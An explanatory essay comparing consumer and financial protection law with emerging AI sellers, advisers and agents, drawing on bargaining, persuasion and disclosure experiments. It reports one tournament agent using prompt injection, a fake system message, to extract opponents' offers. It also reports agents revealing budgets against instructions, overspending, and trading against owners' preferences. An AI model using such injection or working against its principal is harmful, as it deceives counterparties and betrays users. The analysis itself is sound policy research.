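# Consumer and financial protection law as a model for rules on how AI deals with people

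## Why does the law protect one side of a bargain, and by what means?

Consumer and financial protection law governs dealings between people and the businesses that sell to them, lend to them or advise them about money. Much of it exists because the two sides are seldom equal. A bank knows its loan contracts better than the borrower does, and a broker who compares funds all day reasons about them better than a client who buys one every ten years. The outmatched party is the side that knows less or reasons less well about the deal. AI systems now sell to people, advise them and shop for them, and in some of these tasks they outmatch the person they deal with. This raises the question of which existing protections would still work if the stronger party were an AI system.

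Suppose a woman of 60 with $200,000 of retirement savings in a former employer's plan talks to an AI system about what to do with the money, then moves it into an investment product the system proposed. She will not find out for years whether she chose well. *Consumer Financial Protection*, by Campbell, Jackson and two other Harvard academics, explains why people learn so little from choices like hers. People make such choices rarely, the results may take decades to arrive, and luck distorts those results. Friends are not much help either, since people avoid talking about their own finances.

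### Let the buyer beware

The law starts from the idea that adults look after themselves. Under the rule of caveat emptor, Latin for "let the buyer beware", the buyer inspects the goods and bears the loss if he misjudges them. In 1603 an English court refused to return the £100 that a man had paid for a bezoar, a stone from an animal's gut that people credited with magical healing powers. The stone was not a bezoar, but the seller had only said that it was one and had not guaranteed it. Buyers could still sue for fraud if a seller deliberately misled them. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes two obligations that have changed little over the centuries: buyers look out for their own interests, and sellers deal honestly.

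The U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) shows how much room the law leaves between lying and telling everything. In February 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Organ learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. He went straight to a trading house and bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco, about 120,000 pounds, for $7,544.69. The seller's partner asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. By the seller's account, Organ kept silent. Once the news spread, the tobacco's value rose by 30 to 50 percent, and the sellers took it back by force.

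Chief Justice Marshall wrote that Organ had no duty to share what he knew, because a contrary rule would be hard to keep within limits where both sides had equal access to the news. But each side had to avoid saying or doing anything "tending to impose upon the other", and the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had broken that rule. Organ's lawyer had argued that his client had merely got up earlier, and that a rule of equal knowledge would be "romantic" because two traders never know exactly the same facts or draw the same inferences from them.

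The opposite view is much older. A long footnote in the printed report of *Laidlaw* translates the French jurist Pothier, who held that fairness in a sale consists in equality, and that superior knowledge on one side destroys it. Pothier discussed Cicero's story of a grain merchant who reaches starving Rhodes ahead of a fleet of other grain ships and sells at famine prices without mentioning the fleet. He found the merchant's profit hard to excuse in conscience, but accepted that no court would undo the sale, because commerce suffers if people can easily escape their contracts. The English Court of Queen's Bench similarly held in *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), half a century after *Laidlaw*, that a buyer who deceives himself cannot escape the contract merely because the seller stood by and let him.

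When a seller lies, the buyer's gullibility is no defence. An encyclopedia company in the 1930s told customers that the books were a gift and that their $69.50 paid only for a loose-leaf updating service. In fact, $69.50 was the ordinary price of the two together. The people who fell for this included doctors and college professors, yet an appeals court thought nobody would be "fatuous enough" to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), holding that citizens have no duty to suspect the people they do business with and that the law protects the trusting as well as the suspicious.

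Modern statutes keep the default but also state its limits. Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, to respect "the general principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions". The Act also requires the regulator to consider how much experience different consumers have, and to expect from firms a level of care that matches the risk and the customer's capabilities. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an essay on law and the psychology of choice, recommends a similar working presumption that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of her own well-being, so far as she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases. Most of the case for protection comes from situations where one of those two conditions isn't met. A third ground arises when a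 person relies on someone else's judgment instead of her own.

### Three failings

The failing that economists understand best is missing information. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how much damage it can do. Suppose the quality of the cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values her car at *x* and a buyer would value it at 1.5*x*, so for every car there is a price that would leave both better off. But only the owner knows *x*. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars that are worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer who works this out values an average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, and will not pay *p*. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car. Honest owners lose as well as buyers, which is why a rule that forces the disclosure of reliable information can help both sides.

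Information helps people less when they cannot use it, and even people who have all the facts can judge poorly when a decision is complex or they are under pressure. Campbell and colleagues report that only 24 percent of older respondents to an American survey answered all three basic financial questions correctly. Pressure makes matters worse, and sellers can create it. Dickinson describes shopping sites that run fake countdown timers beside a "limited-time" price that never changes.

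Competition may not protect people from their own mistakes. Campbell and colleagues give the example of "free" bank accounts that make their money from overdraft fees. Customers who underestimate how often they will overdraw pay the fees, and in effect they subsidise careful customers, who pay nothing. If a rival bank offers an account with one honest price, careful customers stay where they are because they like the subsidy, and careless customers stay because they don't see what they would save. The rival doesn't gain by educating careless customers either, because they would then start avoiding the expensive services. The bad product therefore survives in an open market, even though every customer is free to leave.

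The typical problem with advisers is a conflict of interest, which arises when an adviser gains from a choice that is worse for the client. For example, one pension product may pay him a commission while a cheaper one pays him nothing. The client came to him because she could not judge the products herself, so she will struggle to notice that his advice is biased. She is also less wary of him than she would be of a car dealer.

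American law comes close to naming all three failings. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and gave it power over "abusive" practices in consumer finance. Under the relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024), a firm commits an abusive practice if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a product's terms. It also does so if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of these:

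- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect her own interests
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in her interests

None of these three grounds requires a false statement, so a lender who silently profits from a borrower's ignorance, as Organ did from the tobacco seller's, runs a legal risk that Organ did not. Caveat emptor survives in the same section's test for "unfair" practices, which covers only injuries that consumers could not reasonably have avoided.

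The second of the three failings matches only loosely. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2023) treated "inability" mainly as a lack of bargaining power, as when a customer cannot switch providers or negotiate the contract. Muddled reasoning fits better under lack of understanding, and under the statement it does not matter how that lack arose or whether the firm caused it. The bureau withdrew the statement in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The withdrawal did not change the wording Congress enacted.

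### Eight families of protection

Lawmakers have answered these failings in many ways, which fall into eight families. For the woman with the $200,000 they would work roughly like this:

- Inform: the seller must tell her specified facts, such as the yearly fees on the new product. Such a rule is a disclosure mandate.
- Delay: she must wait some days before the transfer goes through, or she may undo it within a set time without giving a reason.
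- Impose duties: her adviser may recommend only what suits her circumstances, or must put her interests ahead of his own.
- Remove conflicts: no product provider may pay her adviser a commission.
- Provide a representative: somebody independent of the seller examines the deal on her behalf.
- Sort people: only buyers with enough wealth or experience may buy the riskiest products.
- Restrict the deal: the law caps the fees or bans the product, whatever she would agree to.
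- Compensate: a court or an ombudsman orders the firm to make good her loss.

These families differ in how far they override the consumer's choice, and lawmakers tend to use the milder ones first. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, describe information as the main corrective in European Union consumer law. Control over the content of contracts comes second, because it interferes more with people's freedom to agree to what they like. This ordering assumes a consumer who is capable of choosing, whom EU law calls the "average consumer". Dickinson illustrates the dispute over stronger measures with caps on interest rates. Supporters think that interest above a certain level is simply unfair. Critics answer that borrowers know their own circumstances best, and that a cap prevents people with poor credit histories from borrowing. Proposals to restrict what an AI system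 may sell will meet the same objection.

### The three places an AI can stand

"Talking to an AI" covers at least three legal situations. If the company behind the new product runs the system to sell that product, she faces an AI counterparty, which bargains with her or sells to her on the company's behalf. If the system tells her what to choose, it is an AI adviser, whoever pays for it. If she has told a program of her own to find the best home for her savings and move them there, that program is a user's agent. Terryn and Martos Marquez describe traders using AI to predict how consumers will react and to estimate the highest price each will pay, and a tool called CLAUDETTE that searches online contracts for unfair clauses on the consumer's behalf.

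The roles matter because people expect different things from each. People don't expect loyalty from a counterparty, so the protections that matter most in that role cover information, pressure and the terms of the deal. But loyalty is most of what an adviser or agent offers. An agent also poses a further danger because it can act before its user has seen what it chose.

In practice, the roles of adviser and seller overlap. A pension company's chatbot may ask a customer about her health, mortgage and plans, as an adviser would, and then recommend the company's own product. The CFPB's withdrawn statement offered one way to handle such a case. It said that when a firm presents itself as acting in a customer's best interest, the customer can generally rely on that. Under this approach, her protection would depend on what the chatbot led her to expect, and a line in the terms of service calling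 it a sales tool would not by itself decide the question.

### Four questions to put to each protection

Every family of protection developed around human sellers and advisers, who get tired, can talk to only so many customers in a day, and can be questioned by a regulator. Four "transfer questions" help to tell whether a protection would still work with AI sellers and advisers.

A rule that corrects one failing in a bargain may leave another in place. If a chatbot tells a customer that its maker earns a commission on a product, she has more information, but the commission still biases the advice. What a rule corrects also depends on the AI's role, since a ban on commissions does nothing about an AI counterparty that openly sells its owner's goods.

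Rules also differ in whether they rely on the weaker party's own understanding. A disclosure mandate helps her only if she reads the fees, understands them and sees that they apply to her. Campbell and colleagues give the example of a credit-card customer who wrongly believes he will always pay on time. Even the clearest statement of the late fee may not influence him, because he thinks it applies to other people. A cap on the fee would protect him whatever he believed. This difference matters more with AI, because a rule that relies on a person's judgement protects her only as well as she can judge after a long conversation with a system that may reason better than she does.

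A rule gives less protection when the stronger party can cheaply adapt around it, and firms have always tried to do so, including honest ones. *Contract Law When the Poor Pay More*, an article on contract law and inequality, argues that firms competing for profit must design their products to exploit predictable errors of judgement. Adapting used to cost money because firms had to rewrite the script and retrain their sales staff. Dickinson observes that digital marketing has brought the cost of deceiving one more consumer close to zero. Lawful persuasion has presumably become cheaper too. If the law prescribes a risk warning word for word, an AI counterparty can recite it perfectly and then spend ten minutes on whatever reassurance works best on that particular customer. A compulsory week's delay is harder to dodge, although the system could keep talking to the customer during that week.

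The last question is whether anyone can check compliance. Dates in a bank's records show whether a week passed between the offer and the transfer. Checking whether an adviser put the customer's interests first requires knowing the adviser's reasons, and Terryn and Martos Marquez point to the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can say exactly what reasoning led a data-driven system to its output. Under the CFPB's withdrawn statement, an enforcer could prove that a firm had interfered with a customer's understanding by showing that the firm intended to, that the interference was the natural consequence of what the firm did, or that the customer was in fact confused. Intent is hard to find in a system that composes a new pitch for every customer, and evidence about one conversation may be of little use in judging the next. However, a chatbot can leave a complete transcript, which a salesman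 in the customer's home never did. The transcript helps the customer only if the company has to keep it and somebody outside the company may read it.

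## How far do AI systems outmatch people in bargaining and persuasion?

If a shopper sends an AI agent to haggle for her and the seller's agent runs on a stronger model, she may pay more than a neighbour with a better agent paid for the same thing. If she deals with the seller's AI herself, its ability to bargain and its ability to change her mind both matter. The clearest evidence of an advantage comes from agents bargaining with agents and from persuasion. When people haggle with AI systems over numbers alone, they have mostly done about as well as the systems.

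### Agents against agents

The experiment closest to a real market took place in December 2025 in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. An AI agent for each employee then used those answers to trade with the other agents in the company's chat channels, and no human could step in. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, including snowboards and ping-pong balls.

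This was one of four markets that Anthropic ran at the same time with the same people and the same belongings. The other three were simulations, but participants learned which one was real only after answering a survey about all four. In two of the markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. This let Anthropic measure the agent quality gap, the difference in results between people represented by stronger and weaker AI agents.

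Comparing the average Opus sale with the average Haiku sale would reveal little, since one group might simply have owned better things. But the same broken folding bike, with the same owner and the same instructions, was on offer in every market. An Opus agent sold it for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic made this kind of comparison for all the goods at once with a regression, which in simplified form splits each price into parts:

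price = item + market + *s* × (Opus sells) + *b* × (Opus buys) + chance

Here "item" covers whatever makes a thing expensive or cheap in every market, and "market" covers whatever moved all the prices in one of the four. The effect of the model is then given by *s* and *b*. From all 782 deals, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more (*s* = 2.68) and bought it for $2.45 less (*b* = −2.45). The comparison rests on the 161 items that sold at least twice, because an item that sold once has no second price to compare. The two all-Opus markets cannot show any difference between the models, but they help to estimate each item's usual price.

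A stronger agent gained its user 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was $20.05. The gain was about a fifth of the median price of $12, but an average effect is better compared with the average price, which a few expensive items pulled up. Users of the stronger agent also closed about two more deals each. Anthropic assigned the models at random but did not control who dealt with whom, so the price estimates may partly reflect Opus agents finding more eager trading partners. The sample was also small and unusual, since the participants were volunteers from one AI company trading household items with colleagues they would see again. The gap might be wider when a business has something to gain.

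People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the prices. Complaints from buyers and sellers can cancel out in an average on such a scale, and a split of 17 to 11 is as consistent with chance as with a real preference for the better agent. Even so, the participants saw all four results, which no ordinary customer would. A seller who sees only that her bike sold for $38 has no reason to suspect that it could have sold for $65, so she will not complain to a court or an ombudsman.

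In Project Deal everyone was both buyer and seller. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated something closer to a shop. The seller's agent knew the product's wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price. The researchers paired nine language models with each other to haggle over electronics, cars and houses for up to 30 rounds. The baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both parts. When a weaker model took over the buying, the buyer paid 1 to 2 percent more, and when one took over the selling, the seller received 7 to 14 percent less.

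The buyer with the weakest agent overpaid by 2 percent, which came to nearly $30,000 because the products included houses and the average price was about $1.4 million. The imbalance between sellers and buyers may matter more for consumers. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the selling model. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buying model. A likely reason is that only the seller knew the wholesale cost. If real shops work the same way, a company gains more from upgrading its agent than its customers gain from upgrading theirs. Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, and found that larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. They worry about consumers who rely on a small model running on a phone while the merchant rents a large one.

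Newer models have since surpassed every model in both experiments, some by several generations, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to what a customer would lose today. But the agent quality gap depends only on one side having a better model, not on how good the models are.

### Can better instructions make up for a weaker model?

Some employees in Project Deal told their agents to be nice to their colleagues, and others told them to lowball, but this made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than friendly ones.

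Anthropic repeated the comparison under tighter control in 2026, when employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and sent an agent to swap it for a better one. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, as Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes. Again the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Agents told to bargain hard had a slight edge, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their owners liked less so that everybody would go home with something, which is not what an owner would expect from her own negotiator.

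In one large competition, by contrast, the instructions given to AI agents mattered a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues' *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a tournament in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents and improved them over time. The entrants came from more than 40 countries. Their agents met in over 180,000 negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with many terms, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). One entrant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it closed too few deals to profit from its toughness. The overall winner, NegoMate, was told to prepare before each of its nearly 400 negotiations by ranking the issues and setting the point at which it would walk away.

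These findings can be reconciled. "Negotiate hard" only sets a tone, and tone won little in either setting unless it was warm. NegoMate's author supplied a method, which few customers could write for themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for agents that bargained on their behalf. The results varied more from person to person than when people negotiated for themselves. A customer may therefore fall behind because she has a worse model or because she is worse at briefing it. Vaccaro, quoted in the Chinese report, says capable agents could give professional bargaining skill to people who could never afford to hire it, or could add to the advantages of those with the most resources.

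One agent in the tournament, Inject+Voss, also used a trick that no human negotiator could try on another. It sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the system they were running on. The message asked for three offers, from the opening one to the final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. This technique is called prompt injection, which means hiding commands to a language model in the text it reads. The agent did very well at claiming value for itself. Between two people, this would be a lie about a material fact, which even caveat emptor does not excuse. But a customer whose agent revealed her best price would never have seen the lie, so she could not have complained that she believed it.

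### Mistakes an agent makes without any help

Besides losing to a better bargainer, an agent can cost its user money by exceeding the budget it was told to keep to. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated shops, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with between 1 and 3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's stronger models. All of this overspending happened when the budget was below the list price, so it would fall mainly on people who are short of money.

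When buyers had plenty of money, some agents told the seller the budget, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless they had to. The seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted, sometimes paying more than the list price. Even agents that avoided this mistake bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. A few agents haggled too long, continuing after the seller had named its final price until the 30 rounds ran out.

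An agent can bargain well and still buy the wrong thing. One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked whether each agent, after a short chat with its owner, would have ranked them the same way. Agent and owner agreed on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly.

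### People against an AI

Companies already let AI systems bargain with outsiders. Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS has used one to haggle with shoppers. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) give these examples in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* and test how people fare when they bargain with AI. In March 2026 they brought 78 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at the University of Osaka. A third bargained with each other, and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

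The two players had to divide 100 points. The first player proposed a split. If the second player refused, she made a counteroffer, and if he refused that, he made a final offer. If she refused the final offer, both got nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points shrank to 60 percent of their value and the second player's to 40 percent.

Economists solve such a game by working backwards from the last stage, assuming that both players care only about points. At that stage the first player could keep all 100, which would be worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 to him after two delays. At the middle stage the second player would therefore have to offer him 60, which is also worth 36 to him after one delay (60 × 0.6). She would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to her after one delay. So the first player can open by offering her 16 points, and she should accept.

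Hardly anyone opened that low. GPT-5.4 didn't either, offering its human opponent 40 points in 128 of 130 games. People offered the AI 38.2 points on average, compared with 41.7 for another person. Those who moved first ended up with 56.3 points against the AI and 51.4 against another person, while those who moved second ended up with 36.7 and 38.0. Players drew their roles at random, so people did slightly better overall against the AI than against each other.

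That is only partly reassuring. The game consisted of offers and replies, so the model could not make a sales pitch, and the researchers had not trained it to get as much as possible from its opponents. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The experiment also found two habits that a seller could exploit. People accepted 86 percent of the AI's lopsided opening offers in the ordinary version of the game, and 98 percent when the AI's points could end up as another participant's pay. A company might get a similar effect by reminding customers of the people its chatbot works for.

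The other habit is that people sometimes refuse an insulting offer out of anger, even though refusing costs them money, which makes such offers risky. Participants reported less anger at the AI than at human opponents, and in the last five rounds they were more willing to accept an unfair split from it than from a person. If that holds outside the laboratory, an AI counterparty can safely ask for more than a salesman can. But the evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people turned down bad offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans.

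They also review two studies set in more realistic trades. Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers in imagined negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they assumed its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. In the other, by Chen and Huang (2026), human retailers bargained with AI suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. Most results looked like those between two humans, but the AI suppliers won higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

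A general-purpose chatbot may not be the toughest negotiator a company could use. Qian and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Every player valued green chips at 50 cents, but each had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar, so a player who valued a blue chip at 20 cents could profitably sell it to one who valued it at 90. The researchers then had AI systems play the same games. In the version of intermediate complexity, with three colours, human groups captured 59 percent of the largest possible joint gain and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from the same month as GPT-4o, did clearly worse than people.

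A purpose-built statistical program performed better than the language models, capturing between 74 and 80 percent across the versions of the game, the best result of any player. It kept a list of the values its opponents might hold, ruled out those that did not fit the offers they had accepted or refused, and made whatever offer had the highest expected gain. GPT-4o, by contrast, tended to give away more chips than it asked for. Each kind of player played only against its own kind, so these figures do not show how much the program would have taken from a human. Both language models date from May 2024 and are long out of date. But a firm that wants to extract the most from each customer could put such a program behind a friendly chatbot.

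In some informal trials, the humans won easily. Anthropic had a modified version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic has since replaced that model many times. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked another AI agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Unlike ordinary customers, these people set out to break the system and had plenty of time to try. A company can also block sales below cost with a few lines of ordinary software, while customers have no similar safeguard against their own bad decisions.

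### Changing people's minds

Most selling involves trying to change what the customer believes, and AI systems have outperformed people more clearly at this than at bargaining. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader chatted with them and argued for a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus by succeeding. Claude succeeded more often than the humans did, both when arguing for right answers, which raised the quiz takers' earnings, and when arguing for wrong ones, which lowered them.

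The experiment involved real money but not a purchase, and it is easier to sway someone on a trivia question than on whether she needs a new car. Still, the quiz taker was in much the same position as a client with an AI adviser. In both cases, the AI's skill helps or hurts the person depending on what somebody else has told it to recommend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a 2024 model, and nothing suggests that its successors are less persuasive.

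*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes AI models persuasive. It measured how far 19 language models shifted the opinions of almost 77,000 people in conversations about 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

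The pattern seen in political persuasion may not carry over to selling, because people may agree with a chatbot about politics more readily than they would pay it. If it does carry over, a company could build a persuasive AI counterparty without using the largest model, and customers would face specific claims, some of them false, faster than they could check them. The old rules against deceiving buyers would apply to the false claims, but customers would need some other protection against true claims chosen to mislead.

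## Does mandatory disclosure protect people?

Mandatory disclosure, such as requiring lenders to state the yearly interest rate on a loan, could protect people in two ways. Buyers may choose better once they know the facts, and sellers may improve their terms because they expect some buyers to notice bad offers.

The second effect could even protect people who read nothing. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this argument about contract terms in 1979, and Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, call it the "informed minority" hypothesis. Suppose a seller makes a profit of *m* on each sale, and a fair refund clause would cost it *c* per customer. A share *r* of shoppers read the contract and leave if the clause is missing. Per shopper, the seller earns *m* − *c* with the clause and (1 − *r*) × *m* without it. Offering the clause therefore pays whenever

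*r* > *c* / *m*

If a seller makes a profit of $30 per sale and a fair clause would cost it $10, more than a third of shoppers have to read the contract for the seller to gain by including the clause. Schwartz and Wilde's own example, which concerned prices, also required a third of buyers to be informed. The argument further assumes that the seller cannot identify the shoppers who read the contract and offer the fair clause only to them.

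For mandatory disclosure to have any of the effects lawmakers hope for, people have to see the notice, read it, understand it and act on it. Experiments and browsing records show people failing at each of these steps.

### Few people open the contract

Bakos and colleagues obtained a month of browsing records from 45,091 households, including their visits to 66 companies that sold software online. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement for even a second. The 2014 version of the study covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, with the same result. Most of the few who opened a licence read only a small part of it.

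If *r* is 0.002, a seller with a $30 profit will offer the refund clause only if it costs less than 6 cents. Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for a real term, maintenance and support. They estimated that companies would lose less by driving away every reader than by offering the term, and that this would probably still be true with 10 to 100 times as many readers.

This does not prove that the licences were unfair, since a company may treat customers well to protect its reputation. Shoppers were also more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that they look when they have reason to be suspicious. But making licences easier to find would do little, because they are already only a click away. Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding them.

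### When a true notice misleads

Mortgage lenders in the United States used to pay brokers extra for loans with above-market interest rates. The Department of Housing and Urban Development feared that brokers were steering borrowers into such loans and keeping the payment. In 2002 it proposed that brokers disclose what the lender paid them. Two economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, then tested the idea on about 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004, *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*). Each person compared the costs of two imaginary loans, one from a broker and one directly from a lender.

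When the broker's loan was cheaper and the form did not mention his pay, 85 to 94 percent of people chose it. When the form included a notice about his pay, only 60 to 70 percent did, depending on the wording, and 16 to 27 percent chose the more expensive loan. When the two loans cost the same, nearly everyone saw this without the notice, but only about half did with it. Most of those who got it wrong thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper. They seem to have counted the broker's pay as an extra cost, although the form already listed what each loan would cost them.

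Lacko and Pappalardo used shortened forms so that people would notice the disclosure. Fewer people would have read it on a full-length form, so it would have misled fewer of them. The disclosure was misleading partly because only brokers had to disclose their pay, even though a direct lender could earn just as much on the same loan. A rule that made AI advisers reveal commissions but exempted a company's own sales chatbot would repeat this mistake and push customers towards the chatbot.

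In a later FTC study, Lacko and Pappalardo found that the existing mortgage forms did not make the main costs clear to many borrowers, and that redesigned forms did significantly better. The redesigned forms described the cost of the loan, which is what borrowers need to compare, whereas the notice about broker pay left them to work out what the payment meant for them.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

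A disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Some students saw six jars for about ten seconds each, from three feet away, and guessed what was in them. They earned more for accurate guesses. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the guessers.

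In one group, the advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the guesses were too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Guessers in only one of these two groups learned about the conflict, from a line in large bold type under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
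| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The warned guessers did trust the advice less. The gap between advice and guess was about $2.50 wider than when the conflict was hidden, but the advice was $4 higher. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were less accurate, and the guessers earned less, although the drop in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

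Cain and colleagues repeated the experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses instead of coins. Both advisers and guessers had much better information this time. The average price advisers suggested rose from $236,137 when their conflict of interest was hidden to $255,394 when they had to disclose it in handwriting. The guessers now discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

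The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate, and he may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) adds that clients may follow advice they distrust because refusing it would look like an accusation. This pressure eases if the client can decline out of the adviser's sight.

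Other researchers have found in experiments that disclosure makes advice less biased when clients learn how earlier advice turned out, when they can punish bad advisers, or when the profession has a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker answer that these experiments made lying too easy to spot, because advisers often gave figures outside a range that everybody later learned was correct. In real life, a doctor or broker with a conflict of interest can usually defend what he recommended, and may sincerely believe in it. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection fits pension advice, since a client whose pension does badly seldom finds out whether bias or bad luck was to blame.

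No experiment described here tests whether AI advisers react to disclosure in the same way, but the effect could appear even in a system that feels no guilt. If a company trains a chatbot to maximise sales, and customers discount its advice after a warning, the training will favour whatever wins them back, which may well include exaggeration. Customers may at least find a chatbot easier to turn down, because they needn't worry about its feelings. The bias would also be easier to expose. An auditor could give the same system the same customer twice, once with a commission and once without, and compare the recommendations, which nobody can do with a human broker.

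### Payday loans in dollars

A payday lender advances cash until the borrower's next wage payment, for a fee of about $15 to $17 per $100. The yearly interest rate is usually well over 400 percent, and borrowers who cannot repay often renew the loan and pay the fee again. American law already made lenders disclose the yearly rate, with little success. Bertrand and Morse (2009) surveyed 185 borrowers by telephone for *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*. About half said they did not know the rate, and many of the others gave a figure of around 15 percent, apparently confusing the fee with the yearly rate.

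In 2008 Bertrand and Morse tested other ways of presenting the cost at 77 stores of a national lender. Clerks normally handed over the cash in an envelope with a calendar on it. On some days they used envelopes with a new message instead, and the researchers followed the loans of 1,441 borrowers for about four months. The most effective message added up the fees on a $300 loan, which came to $45 over two weeks and $270 over three months. It showed these figures next to the costs of borrowing the same amount on a credit card, which were $2.50 and $15.

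Borrowers who received the usual envelope took out a loan in 54 percent of the following pay periods. For those who saw the dollar costs, the figure was 5.9 percentage points (11 percent) lower, and they borrowed about $55 less per pay period. A comparison of yearly interest rates and a chart of how long people take to repay had weaker and less consistent effects, and a savings planner with a refrigerator magnet had no effect.

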